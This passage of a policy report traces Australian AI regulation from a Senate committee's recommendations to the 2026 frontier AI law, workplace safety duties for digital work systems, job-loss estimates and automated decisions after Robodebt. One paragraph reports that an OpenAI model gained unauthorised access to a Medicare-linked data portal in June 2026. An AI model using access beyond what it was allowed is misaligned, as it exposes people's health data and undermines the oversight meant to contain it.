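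Pocock supported all 13 recommendations but thought some needed to go "further, faster". Consultation on the guardrails had finished in early October 2024, and he wanted a bill in the next sitting period. This was ambitious because the government had not yet settled the law's central definition. He also asked for a national AI safety centre in the next budget. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, had told the committee that the existing National AI Centre's job was to promote AI, which competed with safety. Sadler wanted a separate institute, like Britain's, to study the risks of the next generation of models.

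### From "last resort" to a safety regulator

The government moved away from an AI Act in 2025. That August, in the same interim report that raised the copyright exception, the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had finished looking for gaps in existing law. The commission said AI-specific regulation should be a last resort, as the Coalition senators had argued nine months earlier. Husic, who had proposed the guardrails as a Labor minister but moved to the backbench after the May election, publicly disagreed and called for an economy-wide AI Act.

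The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 matched the commission's position. It relied on existing laws and did not adopt the ten guardrails or an AI Act. In the plan's *Keep Australians safe* section, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources promised to "introduce targeted laws where needed".

A week earlier, the government had announced an Australian AI Safety Institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) said the institute would carry out technical assessments, work with other countries and publish research. It has $29.8 million over four years to test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators. This broadly gave Pocock the safety centre he had asked for a year before. But the government said in its April 2026 response to the inquiry that the institute "will not be a regulator", so it cannot order a developer to fix a model it finds dangerous.

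In that response, the Australian Government grouped the recommendations by theme and did not say which of the committee's first three it accepted. It repeated that established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. This effectively rejected recommendation 1, and without an AI Act there was no law to contain the list in recommendations 2 and 3.

The government changed course three months later, on 15 July 2026, when Albanese promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with legislation to follow in early 2027. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes a new office that will design the standards and "unlock AI training in Australia". These aims may conflict, because a government that wants companies to train models in Australia has a reason to demand less of them. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, Ayres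 presented the standards as a way to secure investment "on Australia's terms".

Webb, Newcomb and colleagues at the law firm Clayton Utz (2026) noted in *From patchwork to playbook* that Albanese did not say whom the standards would bind and that the government had ruled out a single economy-wide framework. The following week, GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) reported a separate set of safety measures. The list from the Attorney-General's Department divides them between ministers, assigning an online duty of care to one, privacy to another and workplaces to a third. This division resembles Option 1 more than Option 3.

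On 20 August both houses of Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with a deadline of 30 November. The Coalition proposed the committee, as the Liberal Party of Australia's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* states, and the government agreed to it.

In September OpenAI reported that in June one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. After this breach, the new committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October with early advice. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.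 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the inquiry and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that on 10 November Albanese announced a new regulator and a law for "all frontier AI companies operating in Australia". The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure during development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents. The regulator could impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would have to assess risks and disclose their safety frameworks. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, though at least one is only to consider requiring companies to report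 misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents.

The joint committee met its deadline, publishing its final report by 24 November. The report supported an AI safety regulator and called for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The Coalition had started the inquiry, although its senators had called an AI Act a last resort two years earlier.

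Recommendations 4, on local AI, and 13, on data centres, were less divisive, and the Coalition senators had supported recommendation 13 outright. The April response offered a new funding round for partnerships between businesses and researchers, and voluntary principles for data centres. The 2026 standards would set mandatory energy and water requirements for large centres. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that local firms still think the government relies too heavily on American companies. The joint committee recommended reserving some computing capacity for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

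The law planned for 2027 would only partly meet recommendation 1. It would be dedicated AI legislation with a regulator, but it would cover frontier companies, while the committee wanted to regulate high-risk uses throughout the economy. The bank could keep using its loan system without any of the ten guardrails, subject only to existing laws. Nothing announced so far would meet recommendation 2, because the government has not proposed a general definition of high-risk uses, either by principles or by list.

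It comes closest to recommendation 3. The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models would have to submit to testing and answer to a regulator, while the shop in Ballarat would have no new duties. However, Albanese's proposal is narrower than the guardrails. It would not give people the right to challenge a decision made by AI, or require that they be told about it. The government also has not yet said which models count as "frontier". If it sets the threshold too high, a developer could avoid the law with a model that is slightly less powerful but still dangerous.

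## Workers, workplace surveillance and automated decisions

Albanese's proposed law would cover frontier AI developers, but most of what Sheldon's committee heard about work concerned employers that use AI, often much simpler systems, to hire people, allocate shifts and measure how fast people work.

### What unions and employers told the committee

Employer groups expected AI to change more jobs than it destroyed. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry cited the International Labour Organization's estimate that AI could fully automate only 2.3 per cent of the world's jobs but augment 13 per cent. It also cited a forecast that AI and automation could add between $170 billion and $600 billion to Australia's economy by 2030, a range too wide to be much use for planning. Steven Worrall of Microsoft spoke of 200,000 new jobs.

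Unions doubted that workers who lost their jobs to AI would get the new jobs it created. The Finance Sector Union said the most exposed roles tend to require less education and training, so the workers AI replaces are unlikely to move into jobs developing it. The MEAA, the media and entertainment union, expected many displaced workers to compete for low-paid work instead and push wages down further. Other witnesses worried about trainees, who often learn a trade by doing the simple tasks that AI can take over.

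The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence expected AI mainly to support existing jobs, but thought job losses would fall disproportionately on women and people in lower socioeconomic groups.

The Victorian Trades Hall Council described employers logging keystrokes, reading emails and collecting data on workers' behaviour and emotions. It warned that AI could help employers predict who was likely to take industrial action. The committee's most concrete case came from France, where the data protection authority had fined Amazon €32 million for "excessively intrusive" monitoring of warehouse workers. Amazon told senators that it did not use that technology in Australia and would support "reasonable limits" on surveillance. The French case shows what employers can do with the technology, but not how common its use is in Australia. Information Age's *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance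 of Australian workers* (2026) suggests that surveillance of Australian workers has since grown.

The Shop, Distributive and Allied Employees Association, which represents retail and warehouse workers, complained about software that writes rosters and announces them through an app. Casual workers keep checking the app because they need the shifts. Parents and carers get little chance to explain when they can't work, although the law often requires employers to consult them.

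Nicholas Davis of the University of Technology Sydney said his institute's research in nursing, retail and the public service had found that workers were "invisible bystanders" when employers brought in AI. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) cited data showing that workplaces where staff have a say in AI report fewer hazards, such as heavy loads and long hours. This is only weak evidence that consultation makes AI safer, because employers who consult their staff may run safer workplaces anyway. The Victorian Trades Hall Council gave a more practical reason to consult, saying that British manufacturers that rushed into automation had overestimated the technology, laid off large numbers of workers and had to rehire them a few months later.

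### Recommendations 5 to 7 in a warehouse

Suppose software in a warehouse sets each worker a target of collecting 150 items an hour. It times the gaps between scans, raises the target when most people meet it, and offers fewer shifts to those who fall behind. One worker hurts her back trying to keep up, slows down, and gets no shifts the following week.

Under recommendation 5, the legal definition of high-risk AI would clearly include AI that affects people's rights at work. The warehouse would then have to follow the ten guardrails. It would not necessarily have to lower the target, but it would have to assess the software's risks, make sure a manager could overrule the software, tell workers that the software was allocating their shifts, and give the injured worker a way to challenge the result.

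The government's 2024 proposals paper had already listed automated performance evaluation among the uses that could be high-risk, so the recommendation would mainly add certainty in the warehouse case. It would make more difference to payroll, because the paper described software that fills in pay details from attendance records as unlikely to be high-risk. The committee found this "concerning" because a payroll error can leave someone unable to pay their bills.

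McGrath and Reynolds opposed recommendation 5, arguing that not every use of AI by people at work is high-risk and that more red tape would reduce productivity. The recommendation covered only uses that affect people's rights at work, which would exclude an employee asking a chatbot to tidy up an email. But the payroll example partly supports their objection, since almost any payroll error affects someone's right to be paid. The hardware shop in Ballarat might need a certificate of compliance for ordinary payroll software with an AI feature. The European Union's AI Act is more precise because it names the employment uses it treats as high-risk, including recruitment, dismissal and monitoring performance.

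Recommendation 6 would extend work health and safety law to the risks of AI. That law requires a business to eliminate risks to its workers' physical and psychological health or, if it can't, to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. The business must also consult its workers about the risks, and they can stop work if they face a serious and immediate danger.

In the warehouse, the employer would have to look for risks from the software before anyone was injured, and then address them. It might cap the target, rotate workers between tasks or stop the timer during toilet breaks. If it did nothing, an inspector could order it to act. This would help the injured worker more than recommendation 5 because it deals with the pace of the work as well as how the employer manages the software. The reasoning resembles that of Sheldon's Safe Rates campaign in trucking.

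Unions, Australian AI companies, workplace lawyers and think tanks supported the idea. McGrath and Reynolds did too, as long as it covered only "legitimate" risks to health and safety. They rejected the Victorian Trades Hall Council's description of keystroke and email monitoring as dehumanising. Their condition changes little, because safety law already applies only to risks to health and safety. Employers have to deal with serious stress caused by monitoring, but workers need a different law if monitoring only invades their privacy. Safety law also doesn't stop an employer from replacing its staff with AI.

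In Recommendation 7, the committee asks the government to consult workers, employers and their organisations about whether AI at work needs further regulation. This consultation would not by itself change conditions in the warehouse. The committee said it lacked the time to examine job losses, management by algorithm and new rights against surveillance in enough detail, and left them to a House of Representatives inquiry.

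McGrath and Reynolds also supported this recommendation, but added that the government should not make businesses consult their employees about using AI, provided they follow existing law. That law already requires consultation about safety, so if recommendation 6 brought the target clearly under safety law, the warehouse would still have to discuss it with its workers.

### From the House inquiry to the New South Wales Act

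The House Standing Committee on Employment, Education and Training published its report, *The Future of Work*, in February 2025. It recommended that the government classify AI used for employment purposes, such as hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal, as high-risk. It also called for a code of practice on the safety risks of AI, a ban on high-risk uses of workers' data, and stronger duties on employers to consult staff before, during and after introducing new technology. These proposals were much more specific than recommendation 7, and the Coalition senators had opposed the kind of consultation duty that the committee proposed.

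In its April 2026 response to Sheldon's inquiry, the Australian Government promised to keep discussing AI with businesses and unions, which broadly satisfied recommendation 7. Recommendation 5 no longer applied because the government had dropped the general definition of high-risk AI that the recommendation was meant to clarify. On recommendation 6, the government pointed to a review of the model work health and safety laws, a template that the federal, state and territory parliaments can adopt. State safety laws cover most private employers, so the federal government could not carry out this recommendation alone.

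New South Wales had already amended its work health and safety law through an Act that received assent on 18 February 2026, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. The Act defines a "digital work system" as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. It makes clear that an employer's general safety duty covers the use of such systems, and adds a specific duty to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the way a system allocates work does not put workers at risk. According to LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*, the risks to consider are excessive workloads, performance metrics, surveillance and discriminatory decisions.

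The first three of these describe the warehouse. The law firm Holding Redlich notes that the employer remains responsible even if an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work, so it could not escape the duty by blaming the software supplier.

The Act also strengthens the powers of union officials who hold a safety entry permit. They could already inspect a digital work system if they suspected a breach of safety law, but employers didn't have to help them understand it. The Act lets them require reasonable help to access and inspect the system, after giving between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. In the warehouse, an official could ask how the software calculates the target and whether it allows for breaks.

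Business NSW, an employer group, was uneasy about the law. Greenwood (2026) warned in *New Digital Work Systems Laws* that "what is seen can't be unseen", presumably because software can contain confidential information about customers or the business. The concern is reasonable, but officials can use the power only when they suspect a breach, and the regulator must first issue guidelines on it. Parliament had also accepted opposition parties' changes to the bill's timing and to the rights and obligations it created, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws*.

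According to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, the Act's main duties will start on a date set by the state government rather than on assent, at least a month after the guidelines are published. The regulator planned three rounds of consultation before then.

Mondaq's *Use of AI and automation in the workplace to be regulated* notes that the reforms resemble the Senate inquiry's recommendation on safety law. Unions had been asking for something similar, and the committee had taken the idea partly from them, so the close resemblance doesn't show that Sheldon's committee persuaded the state government.

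National policy moved more slowly. In July 2026, FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* reported new guidance from Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, on how introducing AI can create or change safety risks. The review of the model laws followed on 19 October and called for a national AI strategy to address surveillance, the allocation and intensity of work, and workers' loss of control, according to the Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). A strategy is weaker than the duty New South Wales has legislated. If Safe Work Australia writes model laws on the subject, the New South Wales minister must review the state's Act.

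In Victoria, which has its own safety legislation, Labor has floated limits on AI and biometric surveillance at work (iTnews, *Vic Labor moots workplace AI and biometrics surveillance curbs*).

In late 2026, unions took their case to the new parliamentary inquiry into AI. The Australian Services Union criticised an "uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric" rollout and asked for more transparency (McNamara, 2026, *Worker union criticises 'uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric' AI rollout*). Melissa Donnelly, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), called for a regulator with the power to enforce workers' rights when employers use AI. The ACTU then welcomed Albanese's plan for an AI regulator (*Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*). But a regulator of frontier companies would probably have no power over a warehouse, which can set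 its workers' targets with only a stopwatch and a fairly simple program.

### The 4 per cent figure

The Australian Government took a calm view of job losses in its April response. It cited a 2025 study by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government research agency, which found that only 4 per cent of the workforce was in occupations with high exposure to automation. That is still close to 600,000 people, though not all of them will necessarily lose their jobs. The agency did not expect the largest effects on employment for at least a decade.

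The study based its analysis on GPT-4, which dates from March 2023. By the time the government tabled its response, AI companies had released far more capable models, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. The 4 per cent figure is therefore probably too low for current technology, and the prediction of a decade's delay is hard to rely on.

More recent job cuts are worrying, but AI's role in them is unclear. National Australia Bank announced 2,500 job cuts in early November 2026, including technology and engineering roles. Donnelly said the bank had refused to tell the union whether AI was involved, and the bank's chief executive, Andrew Irvine, later denied any connection, according to *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026). A few days later, Qantas announced that it would cut and outsource 850 jobs while accelerating its use of AI, the Australian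 Council of Trade Unions said. At least some of that work is going to other people through outsourcing, so AI cannot account for all 850 jobs.

The Transport Workers Union, which Sheldon once led, estimated that widespread use of robotaxis could eliminate up to 85,600 jobs without the protections it is campaigning for. Neither this estimate nor the company announcements measure how much of the whole workforce is exposed, so they can't replace the 4 per cent figure. To update that figure, the government would need to repeat the study with current models.

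AI does not seem to have lightened work much for people who keep their jobs. Unions NSW's *AI fails to reduce workloads as unpaid overtime becomes further entrenched* (2026) reported that more than three-quarters of workers had seen no reduction in their workload from AI. One in eight were doing more unpaid overtime than before their employer introduced AI, though the increase could have other causes.

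### Automated decisions after Robodebt

Automated decisions can cause harm without using AI. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the government averaged people's annual income across the year and used the result to claim that it had overpaid them welfare. Someone who had worked for six months and lawfully received benefits for the other six could get a bill for money they did not owe. The scheme was unlawful, and a royal commission reported on it in 2023. A law that covered only AI would not have applied to it, because the error came from simple arithmetic.

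AI may also make decisions that nobody can explain, and it can repeat old discrimination. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence heard about an Amazon recruitment tool that was trained on past résumés, mostly from men, and marked women down for technical jobs. Anton van den Hengel of the University of Adelaide argued that machines are easier to correct than people, because "you can ask a machine how biased it is" and get a true answer. He was right that an employer can test software with thousands of identical applications from men and women, which it cannot do with a manager. But a system's own account of its reasoning can be wrong, and the ARC Centre of Excellence on Automated Decision-Making and Society told the committee that even the largest technology companies struggle to control bias.

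Recommendation 11 was for the government to carry out three proposals from its review of the Privacy Act. The most important, Proposal 19.3, would let people request meaningful information about how an organisation made a substantially automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on them. If a bank's software rejected a loan application, the applicant could learn that a missed payment had counted against her, and tell the bank if the record was wrong.

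The Law Council of Australia wanted explanations to include the training data, the rules a system follows and how its developers had dealt with bias. Simon Bush of the Australian Information Industry Association thought it unfair to make companies that had spent tens of billions of dollars on a model reveal the algorithm. His objection is reasonable if it means publishing a whole model, but the loan applicant needs only the reasons for one decision. With generative AI, the bank may be unable to give reliable reasons, which is why Castlepoint Systems, an Australian AI company, opposed using large language models for decisions that could harm someone.

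Recommendation 12 backed the royal commission's call for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor it. Under the framework, people would have a clear way to seek a review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the algorithms. A 2024 study found automated decision-making in every portfolio of the New South Wales government. In August 2024, the federal Attorney-General's Department told senators that it had not comprehensively audited the use of automated decision-making across the federal government.

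The Coalition senators withheld a final position on both recommendations until the government had finished consulting. Shoebridge supported both, and the Greens' third recommendation proposed allowing automated decisions without human intervention only where they leave the person better off. Software could then approve a pension by itself, but an official would have to decide on a refusal or a debt. Under this rule, an official would have had to approve each Robodebt debt before the bill was sent, although this would have offered little protection if the official merely approved whatever the computer produced. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to a decision that grants someone a payment but sets it too low.

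The government has carried out part of recommendation 11. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies the kinds of substantially automated decisions they make that affect people's rights or interests, and the kinds of personal information they use to make them. A loan applicant will be able to read in a lender's policy that software assesses applications using income and repayment history, but she won't learn from it why the software rejected her application.

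The new duty will help the warehouse worker even less. The Privacy Act generally exempts private employers' records about their current and former staff, so her employer probably won't have to mention the software that took away her shifts. The duty is more likely to help job applicants, because the exemption does not normally cover people the employer has never hired.

The Australian Government agreed to Proposal 19.3 in 2023, but by April 2026 it was only "considering" the proposal as part of its work on government services. If the proposed right applies only to those services, it will help someone challenge a welfare debt but not a decision by a bank or an employer.

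On recommendation 12, the government said in the same response that it was still developing the legal framework, which would cover automated systems whether or not they used AI. It had accepted the royal commission's recommendation for a monitoring body, but did not say which body would do the monitoring or when it would start.
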